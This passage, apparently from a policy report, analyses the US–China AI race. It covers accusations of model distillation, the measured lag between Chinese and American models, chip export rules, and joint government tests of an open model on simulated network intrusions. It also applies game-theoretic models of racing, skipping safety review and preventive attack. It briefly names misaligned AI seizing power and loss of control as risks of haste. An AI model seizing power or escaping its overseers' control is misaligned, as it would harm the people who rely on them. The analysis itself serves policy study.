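In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejects the accusations and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, and they don't show how much anyone learned from those exchanges. SCSP is alarmed by the practice but credits Chinese engineers with real advances, and warns that benchmark scores can't separate these from the gains of distillation.

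Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which Anthropic had released only the month before, Nusca (2026) reported for Fortune. A month is far too short to train a large model from scratch, so even if Kratsios was right, Fable's answers can only have influenced the last stages of K3's training. K3 still beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

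### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research group, has tracked the gap between American and Chinese models with an index that combines many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

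Other measurements differ, partly because they test different skills. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on short hacking tasks and found it level with a closed model released five months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July, gives an overall lag of four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, but that is a difference in performance and can't be converted directly into months.

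None of these figures is a copying ratio. A lag in months corresponds to $d + cw + r'$, the whole time from when a result appears to when the rival completes its version. If the leader had spent eight months on the model, and the rival had seen it at once and skipped review, a four-month lag would mean $c = ½$, but developers seldom publish how long the work took. The lags are also measured from public release, so rivals are further behind what the leader is using internally.

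Mahmood thinks the lag is evidence of copying, because independent inventors would be very unlikely to stay a few months behind so consistently. Under the margin formula, a copier does stay a constant distance behind the leader, but the actual gap has varied. On the same Epoch AI index, SCSP shows it shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. A company that copied nothing, but read the same published research and bought slightly worse chips, might also stay a few months behind.

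He also cites insiders who believe that states regularly steal the weights of leading American models. If the thieves released those models as their own, the lag would be close to zero. So either such thefts are less common than the insiders believe, or the thieves keep the models for their own use, in which case the thefts wouldn't show up on public benchmarks.

The size of today's gap may be irrelevant to a leader that intends to stop and check its work. In a December LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They separate the progress Chinese developers make with their own chips, talent and data from the progress that depends on the United States, including through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models. Suppose the leader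 pauses for a year, and consider two possible rivals that are both five months behind and look exactly alike before the pause. One can only copy, so it catches up after five months and then has nothing left to copy. The other can make its own advances at the same pace, so it spends the remaining seven months getting ahead.

### The November rule on remote chips

The United States has tried to slow copying by restricting computing power as well as access to its models. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia's processors abroad instead of importing them. On 19 November 2026 a rule took effect that requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model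 rollouts* (2026).

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but better safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the chip rule could now push it into 2027. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation. That estimate doesn't include the effect of the chip rule.

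These are expectations from people inside the affected companies, reported a week after the rule began, and nobody has had time to measure the rule's effect. If they are right, Moonshot would no longer keep pace in the sense of the formula. If a new model comes out every six months and a company needs a year to copy each one, it falls another six months behind each time. It can avoid this by skipping a generation and copying only the newest model, which can usually do whatever the older ones could. Developers can also reduce the number of chips they need. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week, and says it performs as well as models three to four times its size.

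### How quickly others matched Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. The coalition in the software-repair plan would want to restrict its flaw finder in a similar way, so it matters how long Anthropic's restriction kept the ability rare.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview hardly slowed other American companies. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared in the same month, both far exceeded that trend. OpenAI could hardly have copied a restricted model in a few weeks, so it must have been on course for the same ability. Withholding a result does little to hold back a rival that is about to reach it independently.

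Developers of open-weight models needed longer. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned in June that their models might soon reach similar abilities. AISI was more cautious in its July study, stating that the lag it had measured didn't predict whether open models would repeat the April jump.

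The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July. In one test, a model has to break into a simulated company network that has no active defenders. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On average, K3 got to step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier.

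K3 did much worse at turning known flaws into working attacks. The institutes gave it 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. About three months after Mythos Preview, a company outside the United States could occasionally reproduce a whole network attack but not the hardest part of the skill.

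The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this pattern. That would fit the test conditions, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. Someone distilling from a public version will get few working attacks to train on. A White House memo in April made the broader claim that distilled copies can cheaply match the original on selected benchmarks without matching its real performance, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. But K3 may simply have been a weaker model, since it also trailed in the network attack, and the institutes described their results as preliminary.

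K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A developer can't withdraw a model or monitor its use after publishing the weights, so even a slow, imperfect copier can make restricted capabilities available to everyone.

### Why a rival may prefer to follow

A rival that can copy the leader's results cheaply has a reason not to disrupt the leader's work. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower". It would let the Americans pay for the pioneering work and reach AGI first, expecting to use the technology better afterwards. Espionage would then be a priority, while an attack on American laboratories would destroy what China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an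 AGI built by a private company. He doesn't claim that Beijing has chosen this strategy.

The United States may do the same if it comes second. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises policymakers to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. It also recommends ensuring that American technology doesn't help China. The two recommendations are reasonably consistent as national strategy, but they leave little hope that either country would respect the other's lead.

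To reverse engineer a Chinese system they can only use, American engineers would have to infer the method from its behaviour, whereas a spy who stole the weights would have the system itself. Either way, someone would first have to notice that China had built AGI. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither distinct nor observable, which would make the delay before detection long and unpredictable.

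The case for following also depends on what the leader can do with its advantage. CNAS argues that a state with AGI doesn't automatically gain power, because it has to apply the technology to particular tasks more cheaply than it could do them by other means. If that takes years, a rival that copies in months loses little by waiting. Waiting is riskier against the missile-defence plan, because the rival may have copied four steps in good time and still face some weeks in which only its opponent has a working shield.

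### What is hard to copy

A rival that steals a model still needs computers to run it. The tracking model needs fairly few, since it only has to sort warheads from decoys. But if the rival steals a general AI and wants to design things as fast as the leader, it needs enough chips to run as many copies as the leader does. With a tenth of the chips, it might do a tenth of the work. Its $c$ would then be close to 0 for the general AI itself but stay high for whatever it wants to make with that AI.

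Physical steps can take longer to copy than to originate. The Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, about three years after the project began. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet Union tested a near copy in August 1949, four years after the American test, so the copying ratio was about 4/3. Copying took this long because the Soviet Union, badly damaged by the war, still had to find uranium and build reactors.

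If the leader's factory in the missile-defence plan takes 52 weeks to build and every other duration stays the same, the leader finishes its flight tests in week 21, its factory in week 76 and deployment in week 83. By week 21 the rival has copied the design, the tracking model and the test results, so it can start its own factory without waiting for the leader to finish. If the rival takes twice as long to build, it finishes its factory in week 125 and a four-week deployment in week 129, 46 weeks after the leader. If it builds as fast as the leader and skips the last two reviews, it finishes deployment in week 77, six weeks before the leader. A rival with better industry can therefore deploy first without having designed anything.

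Some knowledge never gets written down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser, and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none had succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working one. This suggests a rival may gain more by hiring one of the leader's engineers than by stealing the drawings. Capable AI might weaken the protection that unwritten knowledge gives the leader, since a model trained on a lot of engineering experience can help fill in what the drawings omit. But it can't easily supply what only the leader's staff have learned from their own failed tests.

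Finally, armed forces have to learn to use what they have. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, expects engineering, production and training to delay the use of an AI's ideas. He thinks the greatest military advantage may go to whoever reorganises its defence industry best, which is mostly a political problem. A badly organised rival therefore gains less from a copied design, but the leader faces the same problems. If the leader needs a year of exercises before it trusts its shield, the rival has another year to catch up.

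### Copying against the two plans

In the missile-defence plan, a rival's copy of the shield doesn't have to be as good as the original. The leader loses much of its power to threaten a rival once it can't be sure that enough of its missiles would get through. Even an imperfect shield, built from stolen designs a few months later, might create that doubt. Copying alone can therefore keep the plan from being decisive, unless the leader uses its head start to do something lasting.

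In *Novelty and Disclosure in Patent Law* (1990), the economists Suzanne Scotchmer and Jerry Green modelled a milder version of the leader's problem, in which firms reach a large invention by way of a smaller one. A patent protects the smaller invention but also discloses technical information that helps competitors with the next step. A firm may therefore prefer to keep a patentable discovery secret. A state building a missile shield has even less reason to disclose anything, since a patent on its tracking model wouldn't stop a hostile government from using it.

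James Bessen and Eric Maskin took a more favourable view of copying in *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation* (2009). They considered inventions that build on one another, with different firms trying different lines of research. Imitators reduce what an inventor earns from its current product, but they also make the next improvement more likely. Because the inventor can build on that improvement, it may be better off with imitators. Their result doesn't apply to the missile-defence plan, even though its steps build on one another, because every improvement to the rival's shield harms the leader.

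It carries over very well to the repair tool. A rival state can use its copy on systems the coalition might never have been allowed to touch. Its engineers know their own software best and will probably find cases the tool gets wrong, and the coalition can adopt their corrections. The coalition isn't selling the tool, so it has no profits to lose. A copying ratio of zero would be ideal, preferably with rivals copying the tool during the trial instead of waiting for the rollout.

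The flaw finder remains the exception. The coalition finishes building it in week 11 but doesn't complete the rollout until week 35. If open-weight models match it after four to seven months, the lag AISI measured for hacking, anyone could have an equivalent tool between week 28 and week 41. If that happens in week 28, attackers get it just as the rollout begins. Matching it might take longer, since outsiders can't distil a tool that the coalition never lets them use. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in the same month, so the coalition can't count on being the only one with such a tool even in week 11.

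Each repair also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the repair. Computers that haven't yet received the repair then become easier to attack. The coalition therefore gains from copying only as long as the repairs spread faster than knowledge of the flaws.

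## Racing to finish first

A rival may be able to overtake the leader if it can do original work as well as copy, since copying alone means waiting for the leader's last result. Such a rival has to decide whether to try. Seeing the leader's progress may convince it that it has already lost, or alarm it into working faster and checking less.

Economists studied the same decision in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which firms spend money on research and only the first to succeed gets the patent.

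### Why a follower may give up

In Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, two firms pursue an invention worth $V$ to whoever makes it first. Research costs $K$ a month. A firm's chance of success each month, $\mu$, grows with the time it has already spent on the problem, so its expected profit for the month is

$$\mu V - K$$

Two firms race to succeed first, and one starts slightly earlier. At any point in the race, a firm's expected profit from working a little longer depends on its experience. It is negative at first and becomes positive as the firm gains experience. A firm working alone would expect to make money overall, but if both keep going until one succeeds, both expect to lose money.

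The late starter quits immediately, even if it is only one day behind and has almost as good a chance of winning. If both firms carried on, the early starter would eventually have enough experience to expect a profit even against competition. On the first day this happens, the late starter, slightly less experienced, would still expect a loss, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter has no reason to pay for research the day before, or the day before that, and so on back to the beginning.

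Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found something similar for a race between two players. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and when competition does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage. The outcome depends on who is ahead, but also on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. For example, a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might value a shield far more than the leader does.

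This kind of reasoning also assumes that players care only about their own winnings. Experiments on a much simpler game suggest that many people don't. One person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about their own winnings would accept any positive amount. But in an early test with 42 students in Cologne, the second person turned down almost 20% of the offers, including an offer of 3 marks out of 7 (Osborne 2004, *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*). A government might likewise keep racing at a loss because it can't bear to let an opponent win.

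### How luck keeps a race alive

The late starter has no hope because it can never get ahead in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues gave it a chance by splitting the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable one, and everyone learns immediately when a firm completes the first stage. A less experienced firm can get lucky, complete that stage first and become the favourite, which they call leapfrogging.

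Suppose a firm in the second stage has a constant chance $\theta$ of success per year, pays $K$ a year and discounts future money at a rate $\rho$. Its expected profit depends on whether the other firm has got there too:

$$\text{alone: } \frac{\theta V - K}{\rho + \theta} \qquad\qquad \text{with a rival: } \frac{\theta V - K}{\rho + 2\theta}$$

If the patent is worth 100, the chance is 50% a year, the cost is 10 a year and discounting is negligible, the second stage is worth 80 to a firm alone and 40 to each of two firms. A firm still in the first stage would have to keep paying for a chance to reach a second stage worth 40, and might lose the patent before reaching it. The firm gives up if it is far from a preliminary invention, but carries on if it has enough experience to expect one soon.

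Completing a visible task can therefore lead some rivals to quit while others keep racing. A successful interceptor test, for example, would discourage a state that had barely begun designing its own, but not one that already had prototypes.

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) also added chance to their race. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

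### A small race, step by step

A follower can catch up through luck, but also by working harder when the leader can't see it. Fudenberg and colleagues modelled this as a race divided into periods, in which each side sees what the other has finished but not what it is doing now. Here is a version with numbers.

In each period, a side can complete one task at a cost of 1, sprint through two at a cost of 3, or give up. The first side to finish every task wins 20. If both finish in the same period, the side that has done more work in total wins, and they share the prize if they have done the same amount.

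Suppose the leader has one task left and the follower two. If the leader expected the follower to quit, it would do its last task at the normal pace. But then the follower could sprint, finish level and gain $10 - 3 = 7$. If the follower expected the leader to sprint, it would quit, because sprinting would lose it 3. So both need to be unpredictable. The follower is indifferent between sprinting and quitting when the leader has a 30% chance of going at the normal pace, since $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. The leader gets $20 - 3 = 17$ for certain by sprinting, and is indifferent between sprinting and the normal pace when the follower has an 80% chance of quitting, since $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 17$.

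Working backwards from the end gives the other positions in which the follower is one task behind:

| Leader's tasks left | Follower's tasks left | Value to the follower of drawing level | Chance the leader sprints | Chance the follower quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 57% | 92% |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 57% | 89% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 25% | 92% |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 25% | 91% |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

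Catching up is worth less when many tasks remain, because once the sides are level, both sprint all the way to the finish. With seven tasks to go, catching up isn't worth the effort of even one sprint, so the follower quits. A follower two or more tasks behind always quits, because one sprint would still leave it behind.

The follower usually gives up, but the leader may still sprint. The chance that it does rises from 25% with four tasks left to 70% with one. A bigger prize makes sprinting more likely. If the prize is 40, the leader sprints through the last task 85% of the time. Fear has the same effect as a bigger prize. A rival that would lose 20 if the leader won, whether or not it had raced, behaves as though the prize were 40.

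Fudenberg and colleagues also found that as the periods get shorter, even a follower one task behind gives up. The leader can then see the follower's sprint almost as soon as it starts and respond. So the follower is discouraged partly because the leader can see its progress. A leader that can't see its rivals' internal models, as is usual with AI, doesn't have this protection.

### What review does to the race

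In a reviewed plan, the normal pace includes the review and a sprint means skipping it. The patent models assume that a leader under threat can sprint too, but a leader that has promised to review every task can't, which changes the follower's decision.

When the leader has four tasks left and the follower has five, the follower quits 92% of the time in the table. But if the follower knows that the leader will review every task whatever happens, it can sprint twice, do the last task at the normal pace and finish in three periods, while the leader needs four. The follower wins 20 at a cost of 7, so it certainly races. Even from two tasks behind, it can finish level and gain at least $10 - 7 = 3$. The leader therefore now needs to be three tasks ahead instead of two.

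If AI is faster, even this isn't enough, because a rival that skips review can finish the whole plan while the leader is still doing its last task.

The leader could try to regain its advantage by threatening to drop its reviews if a rival came close. In the model, if the leader is at least two tasks ahead, the follower quits and the leader never has to carry out the threat, so it can review everything without hurrying. But if the follower doesn't believe the threat, the leader has to choose between losing the race and using work that nobody has checked.

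Rivals that skip review also take a risk, since they may build on a serious mistake. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, estimated how large this risk has to be before skipping stops paying. In their model, careless developers work $s$ times as fast as careful ones but have a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better. When the final prize is close and large, everyone is better off if all are careful, provided that

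$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

But careful behaviour only spreads by itself if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

Between these two values, developers copy one another in skipping review, which leaves them all worse off. For a plan with four weeks of work and three of review per task, $s = 7/4$, and this happens when the risk of a setback is between 43% and 81%. If the work takes half a week and review still takes three, $s = 7$ and the range is 86% to 95%. So when AI works faster, skipping review has to be riskier before rivals stop doing it.

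Below the lower value, universal carelessness is even the better outcome in the model, because speed is given a high value and a setback is assumed to be no worse than losing one's winnings. That ranking makes some sense for a new consumer product but very little for a nuclear shield. Han and colleagues also found that careful developers do better when the final prize is far away, since the smaller gains along the way then matter more than winning.

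### When knowing the score adds to the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the leader's temptation to take too few precautions. In their model, teams differ in capability, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting its precautions. The fewer precautions the winner has taken, the more likely a disaster is. The danger in the model grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

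Suppose, for example, that two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. They choose precautions between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfectly safe and 0 means certain disaster. Each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If both know that one is ahead by 0.2, the leader can take precautions of only 0.2, because if it took more, the other team could drop its own precautions and win. The average gap between two such teams is ⅓, so the average chance of disaster is 67%. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each takes precautions of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Taking fewer precautions would improve a team's chance of winning but make victory too dangerous.

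Information can make the leader more careful in this example, since a leader that knows it is ahead by 0.8 takes precautions of 0.8, more than it would if it didn't know its lead. But information is dangerous when it reveals a close race, and close races are common enough that information makes the outcome worse on average. Less hostility would also allow more caution. If each team minded the other's victory only half as much as a disaster, the leader could take twice the precautions for the same lead.

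The model assumes that there is one winner, that teams choose their precautions once, and that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the model leaves out what motivates teams to invest. The model also doesn't let teams adjust their precautions during the race. In a plan with five visible tasks, the leader sees where it stands five times and can cut its next review whenever its lead looks small.

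### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

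The winner could lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90% to choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60%, but after the first round both groups chose it about 56% of the time. A group facing 10%, added later, chose it 64% of the time. Contrary to the second prediction, people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices.

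The finding in the title comes from unplanned analyses. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and excluding each player's first choice made it non-significant ($p = 0.113$). In an analysis that estimated a single effect of position for all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

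The opponent's last move was a much better predictor of a player's next choice. If the player had just chosen Safe and the opponent Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high as if both had chosen Safe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. People seem to respond more to a rival's unsafe choice than to the score.

Even this may not be cause and effect, because each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the game. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't measure how much competition itself adds to risk-taking. The participants also couldn't quit, whereas in the patent models most followers do. And a person risking a few pounds represents a government poorly, since a government has advisers, months to think and much more to lose. The experiment shows that people may take risks because an opponent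 does, even when they bear the risk themselves, but it can't be used to predict how often states would.

### How RAND's results depend on the payoffs

Abraham and colleagues model the race between the United States and China as a choice between careful and accelerated development. The first country to build AGI gets $A$ and the second gets $B$. A careful country has a probability $x$, below ½, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost $L$ from the extra danger. Accelerating against a careful opponent pays if

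$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > L$$

For example, let $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.3$, so the left side is 16. If $L = 10$, two careful countries each expect 60. If only one accelerates, it expects 66 and the other expects 34. If both accelerate, each expects 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did. If $L = 20$, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to be careful, it does better by being careful too, with 60 instead of 56. If it expects the other to accelerate, it does better by accelerating too, with 40 instead of 24.

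A small change in one number therefore turns a race that neither side can escape into one that trust could prevent. Faster AI may make the race inescapable again. If skipping review makes a rival almost certain to win, $x$ falls to nearly 0 and the left side rises to 40, well above a cost of 20.

The result also depends on the assumption that one hasty country does all the damage, so that once the rival has accelerated, the other country's caution protects nobody. If a second hasty country added another 20 to the damage, caution would be the better choice even against a hasty rival. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that could change their conclusions.

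They also consider a longer race, in which AGI has a probability $p$ of not arriving in any given round and countries earn something from their AI in the meantime. If a careful country earns $C$ per round and one that accelerates alone earns $F$, mutual caution holds when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\big[(0.5 - x)(A - B) - L\big] < C - F$$

With the bracket at $16 - 10 = 6$, the payoff per round has to be 0.67 higher for caution than for haste if the chance of AGI in a round is 10%, and 6 higher if the chance is 50%. Caution therefore becomes harder to sustain as the finish gets closer, much as the leader in the small race sprints most often through its last task.

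Useful intermediate results make $C$ larger. In the software-repair plan, a well-checked repair tool can protect hospitals long before the rollout, while a hasty one might break their systems. The missile-defence plan offers little protection until the shield is complete, so neither side gains much from being careful before then.

Another RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic about long races. It starts from a single-round game in which both countries choose to sabotage each other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when the game includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. Abraham and colleagues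 found that repetition could help, but they analyzed a different game. Neither analysis measures what American or Chinese leaders believe the payoffs to be, so both are more useful for identifying which beliefs would have to change than for predicting a race.

### Frightening rivals with an intention

Rivals can start racing before anyone has a visible lead. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) considers a company that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps by hacking its competitors or sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware. Critch argues that the intention does harm even if the company never acts on it. Other developers would see a contest that only one of them could win, and would take more risks to keep some control over the future. People who left the company would spread word of its plans, so competitors would also fear for their property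 and physical safety.

The company would suffer too, because it would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and those people might not trust one another for long. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Critch adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that others would worry about the company destroying the world by mistake, and would try to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own.

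If he is right, a leader can lose its head start before it finishes anything. For example, if an engineer leaves during planning and reveals the aim, a rival that skips review can start the 35-week plan in week 0 and finish 15 weeks before the leader.

Critch gives no example of this happening, and he believed that the leading AI companies of 2022 had no such plans. The history of the atomic bomb offers some evidence that suspicion of a rival's intentions can be enough to start a race. Physicists in Britain and America pressed for a bomb because they feared that Germany was building one. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that the German project had never come close to succeeding.

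Supporters of pivotal acts have replied to Critch. One commenter on his essay agreed that aggressive plans have costs, but thought the real disagreement was about whether anyone could persuade governments to act instead. Yudkowsky criticised Critch's alternative, in which many institutions share the work, including building devices that would disable computers running rogue AI. He asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vaguer proposals only sound milder. His reply suggests that any plan strong enough to stop rivals would frighten them, whoever carried it out, but it doesn't refute Critch's point that frightened rivals race.

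The missile-defence plan has this problem from the first day, but the software-repair plan has it only if a rival suspects that the coalition mainly wants the flaw finder. The rival would then have a reason to hurry to build its own.

### The case against racing

A frightened rival may still be wrong to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a state's own interest, even if AGI is possible soon and the state cares only about itself. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

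They first reduce the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because haste makes several catastrophes more likely. Misaligned AI could seize power, someone could misuse an AI that follows orders, or a frightened rival could start a war. For example, AI that helps locate nuclear submarines might tempt a state to strike first. Technical research alone can't prevent most of these disasters, and a race leaves less time for laws and treaties. Safety research also loses much of its value if a test reveals a problem but everyone is too afraid of falling behind to stop.

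They then reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A slightly better AI may give only a slight advantage, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres to stop that advantage from growing. If AI improves itself so fast that the advantage still becomes huge, the winner may lose control of its AI.

With these numbers, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it gets 1 instead of 0 by racing against one that races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, and it is the better one if there is any chance that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to. They don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

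Their case depends on how much less likely. Let $a$ be the chance that the rival races if the state holds back, and $b$ the chance if the state races. Holding back is better if

$$3(1 - a) > 3(1 - b) + b, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad a < \tfrac{2}{3}b$$

If the rival has a 90% chance of racing against a state that races, restraint is the state's better choice only if it lowers that chance below 60%. The exact threshold means little, since only the order of the paper's payoffs is meant to be reliable. But with any payoffs in that order, restraint is better than racing only if it makes the rival less likely to race.

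In July 2025 they argued that no race had started yet. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and many developers published their models' weights. They also said that states in a race try to slow their competitors down, which the American chip rule of November 2026 does. Restraint is harder to recommend once a rival acts this way, because it may already have decided to race.

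Their argument also fits some races better than others. They weigh the dangers of AGI against the hope of using it to dominate others. A state facing the missile-defence plan may only want to avoid being left defenceless. It can accept that a race would be dangerous and still think that losing its deterrent would be worse.

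## Stopping the plan by sabotage or attack

A rival that can neither copy the plan nor outpace it may still be able to stop it with a preventive attack, which is force or sabotage used now to keep another state from becoming stronger later. Such attacks are puzzling because fighting destroys things both sides value. If the leader and its rival can both foresee roughly how a fight would end, they could agree on that outcome and avoid the damage.

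In an influential answer from 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that the agreement may depend on a promise nobody can enforce. A state that is about to grow stronger can promise to keep treating its rival generously, but it will want to demand more once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large the change in power has to be before no promise is good enough.

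### When a shift in power is too large to bargain over

In a simple model, two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 a year, such as the income from a disputed territory. Either can go to war at any time. The winner takes the whole stream, but war permanently destroys a fraction $d$ of it. One state, the leader, would win a war today with probability $p$, and with probability $p + \Delta$ once its power has grown.

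A rival that attacks today can expect $(1-p)(1-d)$ a year. If it waits, the leader will later insist on at least what it could then get by fighting, which is $(p+\Delta)(1-d)$, and the rival gets the rest. Patient states care little about the income from the short time in between, so the rival does better by attacking if

$$(1-p)(1-d) > 1 - (p+\Delta)(1-d), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \Delta > \frac{d}{1-d}$$

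If war destroys a fifth of the benefits ($d = 0.2$), the threshold is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. Suppose a missile shield would raise the leader's chance of winning from 30% to 80%. The rival can expect $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ a year by fighting now, but only $1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$ after the shield is up. The rival has no reason to believe a promise of 0.56 a year for ever, because keeping it would leave the leader with 0.44, and a leader with a shield could get 0.64 by fighting. If the shield raised the leader's chance to only 50%, the rival could expect 0.6 by waiting, so a deal would hold.

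The threshold rises quickly with the share of the stakes that war destroys. At $d = 0.5$ it reaches 100 percentage points, so no shift in power is large enough to justify a war that destroys half of what the two sides are fighting over. This is one possible explanation for why nuclear-armed states have avoided major wars with one another. When the loss is 2%, the threshold is only about two points. Sabotage involves losses that small or smaller, which makes it much more tempting than war. But it doesn't settle anything permanently, as war does in the model, because the leader can repair the damage and carry on.

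Powell also describes a reason for war that requires no shift in power. Holding off a threat costs money every year, and a state may attack if it expects removing the threat to cost less. A rival that would have to keep building new missiles and decoys indefinitely might therefore attack the shield, even if its decoys worked.

### Small steps and one large one

Splitting the shift into steps seems to avoid the problem. If each of the five tasks adds ten points to the leader's chance of winning, taking it from 30% to 80%, every step is well below the 25-point threshold. A rival that looked only at the next step would never attack. Powell recounts a later model in which Fearon found something similar. States in that model bargain over territory that is a source of military strength, and they never fight as long as a small concession shifts power only slightly. The stronger state keeps asking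 for a little more, slowly enough that the other never prefers war.

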